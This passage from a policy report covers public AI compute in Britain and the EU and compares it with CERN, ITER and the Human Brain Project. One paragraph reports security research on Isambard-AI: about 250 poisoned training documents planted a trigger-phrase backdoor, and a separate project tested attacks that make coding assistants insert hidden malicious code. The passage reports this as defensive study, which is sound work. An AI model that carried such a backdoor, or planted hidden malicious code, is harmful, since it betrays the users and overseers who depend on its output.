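The other site, at Cambridge, opened with Dawn, a machine with 1,024 Intel chips. In June 2026, Cambridge launched an upgrade called Zenith, which uses AMD chips. Zenith cost £36 million and is about six times as fast as Dawn, according to *UK Sovereign AI* (Hazell, 2026). Hazell works for the Bristol centre that runs Isambard-AI.

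DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) commits up to £2 billion to public computing by 2030, including over £1 billion to expand AIRR from 21 to 420 "AI exaflops". An AI exaflop is 10^18 operations a second in low-precision arithmetic, which suits running a model better than training one. Isambard-AI's 21 AI exaflops work out at about 3.9 × 10^15 operations a second for each chip, roughly four times the chip's peak in the number format that most training uses.

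Counting chips avoids this problem. Reaching 420 AI exaflops would take about 109,000 chips like Isambard-AI's. Those chips would have about 7% of the capacity of xAI's Colossus 2 in 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate. DSIT doesn't expect public machines to match private ones, and says private data centres will supply the vast majority of Britain's computing.

Most of the growth will come close to the target year, 2030. The two sites had the same number of chips in April 2026 as in July 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a parliamentary answer by the AI minister (Narayan, 2026). Zenith has since added some capacity. In June 2026, the government announced a £750 million AI supercomputer that will join AIRR, but it is not due to start until 2030. If it is late, the government could make up some of the shortfall by renting cloud computing, which the roadmap already includes.

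### The Edinburgh reversal

A second £750 million is for a national supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh. It will replace ARCHER2, which scientists use for simulations such as climate models, and will also run AI work.

In 2023, the Conservative government chose Edinburgh for a supercomputer expected to cost about £800 million. Labour won the July 2024 election and cancelled the project in August, along with £500 million for expanding AIRR. Ministers said that their predecessors had promised the money without budgeting for it. The University of Edinburgh had already spent about £31 million on a building for the machine. In June 2025, the Labour government committed up to £750 million to a new version, which DSIT plans to bring online in 2027.

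The reversal suggests that British commitments to public computing are weak until construction starts. The Conservatives also funded Isambard-AI, which survived, probably because its main site was already under construction in mid-2024. But the government returned to both cancelled plans within a year, which suggests that demand from researchers was hard to ignore. According to the roadmap, most of the country's public research computers would reach the end of their lives within 18 months. The government promises multi-year funding to prevent such gaps, though a later government could cancel it.

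The American pilot came through a change of government more smoothly. It began under President Biden and continued under President Trump, and NSF now presents it as part of Trump's AI plans. It also had much less funding at stake.

### Who gets time on the British machines

DSIT describes its approach to sharing AIRR as "Inclusivity, but not equality". Anyone eligible can apply, but the largest allocations go to ambitious projects in fields the government considers important. The table combines the routes listed in the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* with the larger calls from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research. Some of these routes have closed.

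| Route | Intended users | GPU-hours per project |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | first-time users and small tests | up to 10,000 |
| Rapid Access | small and medium-sized companies | up to 20,000 |
| Innovator | larger research teams | 50,000–150,000 |
| AI for Science | teams in priority fields | 200,000–1 million |
| AI Open Access | teams in priority fields | 50,000–1.4 million |
| Sovereign AI | start-ups that the government backs | up to 1 million |

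UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* sets out an unusual review process for the AI Open Access route, in which each applicant must assess up to five other proposals or have their own rejected. Applicants don't score proposals that compete directly with theirs. UKRI then sorts the proposals into three tiers. The top tier gets computing time first, with a partial lottery if there isn't enough for everyone, and any remaining time goes to the middle tier, again with the help of a lottery. This process avoids the need for outside reviewers, and the lotteries reduce reliance on small differences in score, which mean little. UKRI and DSIT make the final decision and can pause a project's access if something more urgent comes up.

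DSIT guarantees two government bodies dedicated access to AIRR and lets them decide how to use it. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and weaknesses, and the Sovereign AI Unit backs British AI companies with up to £500 million. The roadmap doesn't give the percentage of AIRR each will get, so other researchers can't tell how much is left for them. The Unit's first call, the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity*, was a pilot in the summer of 2025 that asked research groups to show that a lack of computing, not of expertise, was holding them back.

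Start-ups that the Unit backs can now get up to 1 million GPU-hours each, according to the UK government. One of them, Cosine, is training a programming model called Lumen Sovereign for British banks, defence companies and other users. Hazell argues that Britain needs such models because access to foreign ones can end suddenly. He reports that Anthropic switched off its two most powerful models worldwide in June 2026, after a US order barred foreigners from using them.

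The risk he describes is real, but a million GPU-hours would not be enough to train a replacement from scratch. At the speed Apertus achieved, that allocation would provide about 1.1 × 10^24 operations, less than 1/400 of the compute used for Grok 4. A start-up could get much further with it by adapting an existing open-weight model.

### The largest grant and the 100-billion-parameter model

The largest allocation in the table, 1.4 million GPU-hours, would cost $2.1 million to $4.2 million at the rental prices above. It would cover about a third of the training run for the hypothetical 100-billion-parameter model in the first section, which needs 6 × 10^24 operations, or about 4 million GPU-hours at 40% utilisation.

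Apertus gives a more realistic speed, because it ran on the same chips as Isambard-AI. Its main run averaged about 1.1 × 10^18 operations for each GPU-hour. At that speed, the invented model needs:

6 × 10^24 ÷ (1.1 × 10^18) ≈ 5.4 million GPU-hours

The grant would then cover about a quarter of the run, and the team would have nothing left for trial runs or failed jobs. If the team spent the whole grant on a single run with 10 trillion tokens, it could train a model of about 26 billion parameters. That run would use four times as much compute as BLOOM's, which is enough for a good multilingual model but far from the frontier.

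Isambard-AI could train the invented model in about six weeks if it used all of its chips, but the decision to share the machine widely limits how much each project can use. In its first year, it supported around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users, and every call attracted more requests than it could meet, according to the University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs*. Running without a break, its chips provide about 48 million GPU-hours a year, or 48,000 per project. Switzerland instead let the Apertus team train on up to 4,096 of Alps's chips at once, more than a third of the machine.

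### Research that fits within these grants

Many useful experiments need far less than 5 million GPU-hours. Some involve examining a model's internal workings, and others involve changing its training text to see the effect. Outsiders cannot do either with a model that a company offers only as an online service.

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) supports the National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University, a shared service for interpretability research, which examines the internal calculations of large language models. Users need a large machine to run each model but don't have to train one, so the same GPUs can serve many groups in turn.

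Security research can require training models from scratch. AISI, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic used Isambard-AI to study data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training text to make a model misbehave. They found that about 250 documents were enough for every size of model they trained, up to 13 billion parameters. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the text, which would be hard with a large model. The planted documents only made the models produce gibberish in response to a particular phrase, and more harmful behaviour might require more documents.

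Such a study needs little computing. Training a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens, following the ratio in DeepMind's scaling laws, takes 2 × 10^22 operations. At the speed per GPU of Apertus's training run, that is about 18,000 GPU-hours, so an Innovator grant of 150,000 GPU-hours could train eight such models.

In another AISI study, researchers varied how the pretraining text portrayed AI. Emma Hindley, the civil servant in charge of AIRR, said on the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's podcast *Node to Node* that text about hostile machines like the Terminator made models less cooperative, while examples of helpful AI made them more cooperative. She gave no figures, so it isn't clear how large the effect was or whether it would last through the later stages of training. Researchers on a NAIRR project at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette tested whether an attacker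 could make AI programming assistants insert hidden malicious code while their output still looked normal.

Public computing also supports models for small groups of users. A project led by University College London used Isambard-AI to build language models that support Welsh, Scottish Gaelic and Cornish. NAIRR gave computing time to a group training a model on 134 million captioned pictures to identify insects, weeds and plant diseases.

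Most users apply AI to other sciences, and the director of the Bristol centre, Simon McIntosh-Smith, said on the podcast that health is the largest area. Five of UKRI's six priorities for its biggest grants are also fields outside AI, namely fusion, materials, medicine, engineering biology and quantum technology. The sixth, AI for scientific discovery, covers new algorithms and software. But a group studying the safety of language models for its own sake fits these priorities less well, and may do better working with AISI, which can use its reserved time as it likes.

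## The EU's AI factories and gigafactories

The EU, like Britain, provides public computing mostly by granting time on publicly funded machines. Since February 2025, the European Commission has also planned a set of "AI gigafactories", much larger data centres that private companies would build and own. Public bodies would promise to buy some of the computing time. On 30 July 2026, EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, opened a tender for up to seven sites. By the end of November, it had postponed the deadlines three times and chosen no winners.

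### EuroHPC and the 19 AI factories

EuroHPC is a legal body whose members are the EU, the participating countries and private partners. The EU and the host country share the cost of each supercomputer, and a host site, usually a national computing centre, runs it. OpenEuroLLM trains its models on these machines, and EUROPA has won time on them. The fastest, JUPITER in Germany, ranked fifth in the world in November 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). EuroHPC counts 12 supercomputers as already deployed, but one of them, Alice Recoque in France, will not arrive until 2027.

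An AI factory is a computing centre with a new or upgraded AI supercomputer and staff who help companies and researchers use it. The EU and the host country each pay half, according to Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing. CEPS (2025), a Brussels think tank, puts the total at €10 billion. The Commission chose 13 factories and added six more in October 2025, according to interface, another think tank. Some of the 19 were still under construction in November 2026, according to the Diário de Notícias article *Comissão "lamenta" atraso nas "gigafábricas" de IA, mas entende*.

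Researchers, companies and public bodies in the participating countries apply for computing time through EuroHPC's access calls. Start-ups and small companies can also get free technical help from the factories and from 13 associated "antennas". The Council of the EU's November 2025 draft, *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC*, would also let host countries give EuroHPC some of their own unused computing time, mainly for these smaller firms.

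The EU's supercomputers don't suit every company. Voica of Synthesia, which sells AI video tools, told S&P Global (2025) that they have their own software, so it is much easier to move commercial work between ordinary clouds. According to the Council draft, even the most advanced AI factories can develop "mainly middle-range AI models".

### The road to the tender

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced the gigafactories at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The plan was to use €20 billion of public and private money to build five sites for training frontier models, according to Internet Policy Review's *The AI Gigafactory* (2026). About a third of the money was to be public, according to CEPS.

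The Commission then asked for non-binding expressions of interest, expecting four or five. It had received 76 by the June 2025 deadline, according to BeBeez's *European Commission receives 76 expressions of interest for AI gigafactories initiative* (2025), though the Commission later gave the number as 77. The submissions covered 60 sites in 16 countries and totalled €230 billion, according to two reports by Science|Business. Bienert, of the German AI Association, doubted even then that 70 consortia would be able and willing to build.

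EuroHPC's founding regulation of 2021 did not equip it to support privately led sites on this scale, so the Commission proposed an amendment in July 2025, which the Council adopted on 16 January 2026. The amendment let EuroHPC either contribute to a site directly or guarantee to buy computing time from it, and EuroHPC chose the second option. The EU may spend up to 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and one or more national governments must at least match the EU's payment. A gigafactory may span several locations or countries, as long as one location reaches full size.

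This took longer than planned. The Commission had meant to select the sites by the end of 2025, and EuroHPC then planned to open the tender in February 2026 "or later", according to earlier answers from EuroHPC JU.

### The two lots and two phases

EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) divides the sites into medium (Lot 1) and large (Lot 2), and each site grows in two phases. It counts chips in "H100 equivalents", each equal to the performance of one Nvidia H100. Bidders should install newer, faster chips, so there would be fewer physical chips than H100 equivalents.

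| | Lot 1, up to four sites | Lot 2, up to three sites |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1: minimum chips | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Phase 1: EU money per site | €100 million | €200 million |
| Phase 2: minimum chips in total | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Phase 2: further EU money per site | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |
| Power for equipment by phase 2 | 120 MW | 150 MW |

The EU's share is €1 billion in phase 1 and up to €4 billion in phase 2. With matching national money, public spending could reach €10 billion, and the Commission expects at least another €20 billion in private money. Eighteen member states have signed the agreement to buy computing time jointly, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. A country's commitment lapses if EuroHPC selects no site there.

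At their minimum full size, the seven sites together would have 600,000 H100 equivalents, 40% of Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Colossus 2 in 2026. JUPITER has about 24,000. A large gigafactory running at 40% utilisation would need about five months to match the compute used for Grok 4, if it did nothing else.

### Buying time instead of machines

The consortium that wins a contract raises the money, builds and owns the site, and pays all its running costs. It has up to 18 months after signing to open the site. Once the site passes a technical audit, EuroHPC and the national governments pay for computing time at regular intervals for five years, at prices agreed in advance. They become what EuroHPC calls an "anchor customer", whose guaranteed payments should make it easier for the consortium to borrow and attract investors.

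Public money helps to buy the machines in the AI factories, whereas Lockwood describes the gigafactories as closer to a subsidy for private enterprise. However, public funders pay nothing for a gigafactory that never opens, and investors carry most of the risk that it attracts too few customers. A public governance body must also approve any substantial change in a site's ownership or purpose, and any access for non-European users that raises security concerns.

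Take an invented large site that just meets the minimum sizes, and suppose that computing equipment costs €30,000 for each H100 equivalent.

1. **Phase 1.** The consortium installs 40,000 chips for €1.2 billion. The 17% limit is €204 million, slightly above the fixed €200 million, so the EU pays €200 million and the host country matches it. Over five years, the site receives €80 million a year.
2. **Phase 2.** The consortium adds 60,000 chips for €1.8 billion. The 17% limit is €306 million, far below the €800 million ceiling. With the national match, the public side buys another €612 million of computing time.

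Public funders would spend just over €1 billion on the hypothetical site, half of what the funding ceilings allow for a large site. EuroHPC estimates that a gigafactory needs at least €4–5 billion, so public money would cover about 20–25% of the site's cost.

To receive the full €1 billion from the EU, a large site would have to spend €5.9 billion on computing equipment, more than EuroHPC's estimate for a whole gigafactory. The EU's €5 billion for the whole programme is 17% of €29.4 billion, so to receive it the sites would have to spend nearly all of the expected €30 billion on computing equipment, leaving almost nothing for buildings and power. Unless the sites cost much more than the Commission expects, public spending will probably fall well short of €10 billion.

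Phase 1 money would buy a modest share of each site's computing time. At the rental prices used earlier, and counting a euro as a dollar, €400 million buys roughly 130 to 270 million GPU-hours. That is 8–15% of what 40,000 chips provide in five years. The share could be lower because the contracts also cover software and support, or higher because EuroHPC expects a volume discount.

Even at the low end, one large site would give public users about 27 million GPU-hours a year, more than twice the rough estimate for EUROPA's prize. But the time bought from all seven sites in a year would be less than the roughly 350 million GPU-hours needed for a run like Grok 4's. EuroHPC also asks operators only to make "best efforts" to set aside a single block of chips when a public user wants to train a large model.

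In July 2026, for example, Portugal's government authorised up to €200 million between 2027 and 2033 to buy computing time at a planned gigafactory in the country, according to ABC Color's *Portugal declara de interés estratégico la candidatura a una gigafábrica de IA* (2026). It expects EuroHPC to match this in the first phase and puts the total investment at about €4 billion. Together, these public payments would cover about a tenth of the cost.

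Portugal has been negotiating a joint bid with Spain, which could reduce Portugal's EU funding. Two full-size sites in different countries would split one project's EU funding equally, so Portugal would get €100 million from EuroHPC in phase 1.

### The delays

All bids were originally due on 12 November 2026. The deadlines then changed as follows:

| Change announced | Lot 1 (medium) | Lot 2 (large) |
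|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | 3 December 2026 | 3 December 2026 |
| 5 November 2026 | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 |
| 25 November 2026 | 4 February 2027 | 30 December 2026 |

Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026) linked the first extension to a lack of bids. The lack of bids is weak evidence that companies had lost interest, since the deadline was still three weeks away and consortia often submit large bids at the last moment.

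EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) attributes the second change to member states' need for more time to finish their budget procedures and submit financial commitments. EuroHPC also told bidders in both lots to submit again, because it would disregard all earlier submissions.

The Portuguese business newspaper ECO, citing EuroHPC, gives the date of the third change in *Futura gigafábrica de IA recebe autorização para ligação à rede elétrica* (2026). According to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*, the purpose was to give bidders more time to prepare.

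Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, told journalists in Lisbon on 9 November that the delay was very regrettable. She said governments had asked for it because projects worth billions need several countries and companies to agree on financing and contracts. According to Diário de Notícias, she added that the smaller sites had brought in countries that still had to arrange their budgets, and that parliaments work to their own schedules.

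Jan Kavalírek works on the bid of České Radiokomunikace, a Czech company that already has a large data centre under construction near Prague. He told Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita* that another unexpected postponement looked unprofessional and that bidders needed predictable rules.

EuroHPC still planned to choose the winners in early 2027, so sites would open in the second half of 2028. Virkkunen hoped projects would start within a year, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). If consortia sign contracts only in late 2027, some sites may not open until 2029.

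### How much of the money is certain

On launch day, Stan (2026) noted in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* that the EU had committed only about €1 billion. Matching national funds bring firm public money to about €2 billion, less than 7% of the €30 billion headline figure. The remaining €4 billion from the EU depends on a successor body to EuroHPC and on the EU's 2028–2034 budget, which governments have yet to agree on.

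Companies must therefore plan a full-size site without knowing whether the public side will buy any time on its second half. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, summarising a report by the news site Reporter, says that several participants had become sceptical of the business model, partly for this reason.

The two-phase design reduces the risk somewhat. A consortium has 12 months to expand, starting only when new EU money becomes available, so a company would probably not have to buy the extra chips before then. But the bid must include a binding plan for the full size, and the consortium must be able to expand the site's power supply to match.

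### Who would use the sites

Weak demand is the more serious problem. The think tank interface argues that Europe has too few frontier laboratories to fill sites built for training very large models, and counts only one leading laboratory, Mistral. Mistral is building its own data centres in Sweden and near Paris, according to Techzine's *EU’s €20B AI gigafactory plan faces growing backlash*. The German AI Association warned in May 2025 that the consortia could make a huge investment and not have enough customers.

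The Commission argues that a shortage of large-scale computing is holding back European AI, so more customers would appear once the sites exist. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, also told critics that the sites would offer "sovereign compute", where European law protects a company's data from foreign interference. Some companies and public bodies would probably pay for this, but nobody has published a good estimate of how many.

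The 77 expressions of interest are weak evidence of demand, because they came from those who wanted to build, fund or host the sites, not from future customers. The Czech bid is better evidence, because two of its partners, Spain's Multiverse Computing and Germany's Polarise, want to use tens of megawatts between them. A medium site must have at least 120 MW, so it would probably need other large customers too.

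According to Fakti.bg, industry experts also object that the sites must divide their capacity equally between training models and running them, when about 70% of demand is for running them. The tender contains no such rule for a whole site. The 50/50 split in Lot 1 applies only to the computing time that public bodies buy, with half for tools to build and adapt models and half for ready-made AI services, such as hosted models. In Lot 2 the split is 60/40. The first category also includes tools for running finished models, and the public side can change the proportions in later contracts.

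The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, criticizes the EU's approach to computing in general, arguing that Europe trains models on public machines and then leaves American cloud companies to run them and earn the money. The gigafactories partly address this criticism because they must be able to run models for large numbers of users as well as train them.

### Sovereignty with American chips

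EuroHPC describes sovereignty as the EU's ability to master key technologies and keep control over the sites. Its rules are strictest on ownership and data. Each consortium's lead company must be under EU control, the site must be in an EU country, and its operating data must stay in the EU under European law. Bidders must also plan for a European software system within four years of opening.

The rules on chips are much looser. EuroHPC only encourages bidders to consider European chips by phase 2. The Commission has signed letters of intent with three American companies, AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, to help consortia obtain hardware. El Derecho reports that the Commission presents the letters as part of the recent EU–US trade deal. BTW Media notes that they are neither orders nor guarantees of delivery.

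Cytera (2026), in *Europe's Gigafactory Miracle — or Mirage?*, argues that Europe should support AI computing and not try to build a "semiconductor fortress". That is reasonable in the short term, since no European chip could fill seven sites today. European control of the sites would also help, because an American supplier can't easily shut down chips it has already delivered. But Washington could still block the sale of new chips, and phase 2 depends on buying them.

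American cloud companies could also be among the largest customers. In March 2026, two German AI bodies, including the KI Bundesverband (2026), urged EuroHPC to exclude any consortium dominated by a non-European cloud provider. The requirement for an EU-controlled leader partly meets this demand. However, the tender lets non-European providers rent capacity as anchor customers and exempts the services they sell from the sovereignty conditions. EuroHPC's screening of users still applies. A consortium that struggles to find European customers would have a strong reason to rent much of its site to an American cloud company.

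## CERN, ITER and the Human Brain Project

The European Commission has described its AI gigafactories as "akin to a CERN for AI", although companies will own them and the public sector will only buy computing time on them. CERN is a laboratory that its member countries created by treaty and fund together. Two other multinational projects have had more trouble than CERN. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, is years late and far over its original budget. The Human Brain Project, which the EU funded from 2013 to 2023, had to change its leadership and plans after hundreds of neuroscientists protested.

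### How CERN works

Twelve countries founded CERN while many of Europe's best physicists were leaving for the United States. Its treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), came into force on 29 September 1954. The convention limits CERN to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character", bars work for military requirements, and requires CERN to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available.

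CERN's members pay in cash, according to their average national income over three years. The Council, where every member has a seat, resets the shares every three years. CERN's *2026 Annual Contributions* lists Germany's share as 20.4%, or CHF 252 million, which implies a total of about CHF 1.23 billion. In 2010 the total was CHF 1.11 billion, and Germany's share was almost the same (CERN 2010).

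This income is steady but not guaranteed. In 2010, the Council cut members' contributions by CHF 135 million over five years, according to *CERN Approves Revised Plan* (2010), and CERN slowed its smaller programmes to protect the largest one. In 2024, Germany said it could not afford its expected €4–5 billion share of CERN's proposed next collider, Research Professional News reported.

Each country has one vote in the CERN Council, so Estonia, which pays CHF 2 million a year, has as many votes as Germany. The budget needs two thirds of the members voting, and a major new programme needs two thirds of all members. A country that owes more than two years' contributions normally loses its vote. The large payers have more weight in the Finance Committee, which advises the Council. To recommend CERN's latest *Annual Progress Report* (2026), the committee needed a majority of the countries voting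 and the support of countries that together pay at least 51% of the contributions.

CERN's convention forbids its staff from taking instructions from any government. The staff, fewer than 3,000 people, mainly build and run the machines. Most of the physicists who use the machines, more than 10,000 of them, are visitors paid by their home universities or institutes. Hoos and Irgens, who lead a network of European AI laboratories and campaign for an institution like CERN for AI, argue that these visits spread knowledge to every member country, because the visitors eventually go home.

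Members also want their companies to win contracts. CERN compares each country's share of its contracts with what that country contributes. For supply contracts in the year from March 2026, CERN's *Member States’ Industrial Returns and Statuses* lists France, Italy and Spain as "well balanced" and Germany and the United Kingdom as "poorly balanced". Companies from some poorly balanced countries can bid in tenders with less competition.

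CERN started its first accelerator in 1957, four years after the convention, and a much larger one, the Proton Synchrotron, in 1959.

### The Large Hadron Collider's overrun

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) collides protons at very high energy in a ring-shaped tunnel under the French–Swiss border. CERN's Council approved it in 1996 with a budget of CHF 2.6 billion, which included nothing for unexpected costs, and cut CERN's general funding at the same time. In September 2001, CERN's managers revealed that they needed another CHF 850 million, about a third more.

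Physics Today's *CERN Grapples with LHC Cost Hike* (2001) lists the main causes of the LHC's cost overrun. The superconducting magnets that steer the protons cost CHF 330 million more than planned, including CHF 150 million for extra prototypes. Outside contractors added CHF 150 million, computing CHF 120 million, and problems digging a cavern CHF 70 million. Only CHF 480 million of the overrun was for things in the original LHC budget, and CERN had expected to pay for the rest out of its general budget.

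A review committee found the LHC's design sound but reported "serious weaknesses" in cost control, contract management and financial reporting, according to CERN Courier's *Committee affirms LHC as global priority* (2002). CERN had also left staff salaries out of its project costs, which distorted its decisions about whether to do work itself or hire a company.

Member governments did not welcome CERN's first request, for a 4% rise in contributions, and the laboratory covered the overrun mostly from its own future income. According to Physics Today's *CERN Outlines Plan to Pay for LHC* (2002), CERN expected to save about CHF 500 million over eight years by running an older accelerator for fewer hours and spending less on visiting fellowships and research into future machines. It also postponed the last LHC payments from 2008 to 2010. Switzerland advanced CHF 90 million of its future contributions,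 and the European Investment Bank lent €300 million, a loan the Council had foreseen in 1996, according to CERN (2002).

Delays in making the magnets had already moved the start from 2005 to 2007. About 1,200 staff demonstrated against the plan, and some physicists feared that the laboratory would have little else to offer for years. The collider started in 2008, and in 2012 its experiments found the Higgs boson, which physicists had sought for decades.

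CERN could borrow against contributions that governments had promised by treaty, and it could cut other programmes. It could also tolerate delays, because no other laboratory was building a machine with as much energy and physicists who wanted the results had to wait.

### ITER and its seven members

ITER's builders want to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating. Strong magnets will hold a plasma, an extremely hot gas, inside a steel chamber. China, the EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States founded the ITER Organization by treaty in 2006. The EU, as host, pays 45.6% of the construction costs and the other six pay 9.1% each, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

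ITER's members, unlike CERN's, contribute mainly by building parts. Each member's agency orders components from companies at home and sends them to France, so most of the money stays in the member's own economy and its industry learns how to make fusion equipment. ITER credits each part at a value agreed in advance, whatever it costs to make. Members also pay cash to the central organisation, about €5.4 billion by the end of 2024 according to ITER (2025), so Nuclear Engineering International understates their monetary contribution by calling it "little".

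The problems with the vacuum vessel, the chamber that holds the plasma, developed in this order:

1. ITER divided the vessel into nine sectors, each about six storeys tall. South Korea made four and the EU five.
2. The steel shrank and warped when the manufacturers welded it. Some edges were up to two centimetres out of place, although the joints needed accuracy to within millimetres.
3. ITER accepted delivery of sectors with these defects. In May 2022, it lowered the first module, a 440-tonne sector with other parts already attached, into the reactor pit.
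4. ITER's engineers then reassessed the joints and decided that welding the modules together in the pit would be too difficult. By late 2022, they had also found corrosion cracks in the cooling pipes of the thermal shields, which protect the cold magnets from heat.
5. ITER stopped assembly, lifted the module out and took it apart. Technicians added metal to the edges, machined them back into shape and replaced about 23 kilometres of cooling pipe.

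The ITER members' agencies held the manufacturing contracts, but the central organisation had to make the parts fit. The organisation could not simply move an order to a better supplier, and one bad sector held up work on the others. ITER acknowledged in its 2023 annual report that its new schedule "critically depends" on members delivering good parts on time.

Contributions in kind only partly explain ITER's defects and delays. The first EU sector reached the site only in October 2024, according to ITER (2026), so the module removed from the pit before then must have contained a Korean one. Sectors from a single manufacturer therefore had bad joints too. ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024) also lists the pandemic, the difficulty of making first-of-a-kind components, poor quality control and optimistic planning as causes. Pietro Barabaschi, who has led ITER since 2022, said that the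 old schedule would have slipped even without the defects and the pandemic, according to World Nuclear News' *ITER's proposed new timeline to be submitted in June*.

Companies in France, Italy and Germany made 1,232 of the LHC's magnets between 2001 and 2006 under CERN's supervision. Like ITER's sectors, the magnets came from several countries, but CERN was the only customer. Paying in cash gave CERN more control over its suppliers, but the magnets still cost more than planned and delayed the collider.

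ITER's cost estimate rose from about €5 billion in 2001 to about €15 billion in 2010. The original date for first plasma was 2016 according to Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*, or 2018 according to Nuclear Engineering International. In 2016, the members agreed on a new date of 2025. In 2024, ITER moved the start of operation to 2034 and put the extra cost at €5 billion. Barabaschi would not give a new total because each member pays for its own parts and nobody has all the bills.

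ITER's planned experiments with deuterium and tritium, the fuel for large-scale fusion, have been delayed by four years, from 2035 to 2039. The machine's first start-up has moved by nine years, from 2025 to 2034, but ITER's managers had planned only a brief test for 2025 and now intend to start with a more complete machine.

The cost is less certain. Nuclear Engineering International reports that EU auditors expect the new schedule to cost the EU alone another €4.2 billion. If the other members' costs rise in proportion, the total would be about €9 billion, while ITER's figure is €5 billion. The auditors' figure may include inflation that ITER left out.

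Barabaschi (2025) credits ITER with "unprecedented schedule and cost efficiency" since the reorganisation. He runs the project, but his claim has some independent support. ITER lowered the fifth of its nine sector modules into the pit in May 2026, and the Council confirmed in mid-2026 that work was following the 2024 plan.

### The Human Brain Project

The Human Brain Project began in October 2013 as one of the EU's first two "flagships", ten-year research programmes much larger than ordinary grants. It grew partly out of Blue Brain, a Swiss project to simulate brain tissue on a supercomputer. Its founders proposed to build shared computing tools for neuroscience and "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain".

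Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues (2024), in *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*, a review for the European Commission, put EU funding at €607 million. The project's brochure, *Spotlights on major achievements* (2023), gives the same sum as the total including money from the project's partners. The EU probably paid a little over €400 million, in line with the European Office of Cyprus's *Final Human Brain Project Summit* (2023).

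Many neuroscientists thought that nobody knew enough about the brain to simulate a whole one. In 2014, the leaders of the Human Brain Project planned to drop much of its cognitive research, which covered memory, perception and behaviour. That July, several hundred scientists signed an open letter to the European Commission, calling for a review of the project's science and management and for an independent steering committee.

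The Human Brain Project's board agreed to mediation in September 2014. A committee of 27 people from inside and outside the project reported in March 2015. It told the project to choose fewer and more achievable goals, bring back cognitive research, and set aside money for researchers outside the original group. The project changed its leadership and involved more of its scientists in decisions that a few people had made centrally. Computer engineers also had to work with neuroscientists on the design of each tool.

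Pipa and colleagues considered these reforms successful, although the early dispute still divided the field ten years later. They praised a detailed three-dimensional brain atlas with more than 200 maps, and EBRAINS, an online service where researchers share data and run simulations. EBRAINS had about 8,500 returning users when the project ended. The project had also developed computer models of individual patients' brains to guide epilepsy surgery, but the results of a clinical trial were not yet available.

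The reviewers were less positive about the original ambition, acknowledging that the brain "is still not fully understood" and that attempts to connect the behaviour of cells with that of a whole person were at an early stage. The project never simulated a whole human brain, and Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* reports criticism that its output became "fragmented". The Commission had funded both the project and the review, so the reviewers' admissions are probably more reliable than their praise. The Commission also granted EBRAINS a further €38 million to run until 2026, which is another sign of lasting value.

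### What carries over to AI

| | CERN | ITER | Human Brain Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions | cash, by national income | mostly built parts, some cash | grants from the EU, and partners' money |
| Where people work | one laboratory, many visitors | one site, factories in the member countries | 155 institutions in 19 countries |
| Goal | agreed in the treaty | agreed in the treaty | disputed within a year |
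| Main result | LHC, about a third over budget and three years late | unfinished, 18 years behind its first date | shared data and tools, no whole-brain simulation |

Three projects are too few to separate the causes confidently. ITER, like CERN, has a single site and an agreed goal, so contributions in kind are the most likely reason for its worse record. But ITER is also building a machine nearly ten times larger than any previous one of its type. The Human Brain Project differed from CERN both in its goals and in having many sites. The open letter concerned goals and management, which suggests that these mattered more than the distance between sites.

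The case for contributing cash rather than goods or services also applies well to AI projects. The closest equivalent to the parts that countries build for ITER is time on each country's own supercomputer. OpenEuroLLM has worked this way, with hours split across four machines. Mismatched computers are much easier to deal with than warped steel parts, but the hours still can't be combined into one large training run. Data and staff are easier to contribute in kind, since a team can check a dataset before using it.

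Cash contributions would be harder to justify politically, though. CERN's members can hope to recover part of their money through contracts, as the magnet makers' countries did. An AI laboratory would spend much of its budget on American chips, so its members would compete mainly for the site, its construction and the jobs.

The GPUs for a large training run need to be in one place, like a particle accelerator, but researchers can use them remotely. Hoos and Irgens believe that concentrating people and equipment in one place was essential to CERN's success. A new team that has to learn how to train large models together may need the same arrangement, but EuroLLM's small group worked closely across borders, so a few strong teams sharing a machine could also succeed.

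**An agreed goal** is harder to copy. CERN's founders could promise open publication and no military work because discoveries about high-energy particles have little immediate commercial or military value. A powerful AI model has both. Companies in countries that had paid nothing could use any weights a joint laboratory published, and some members would want their armed forces to have access to the model. In a 2023 student paper on the many proposals for a "CERN for AI", Wright found it unclear whether they aimed to make AI safer or more capable. Governments would have to agree on the goal before signing, or they could face a dispute like the Human Brain Project's with much more money at stake.

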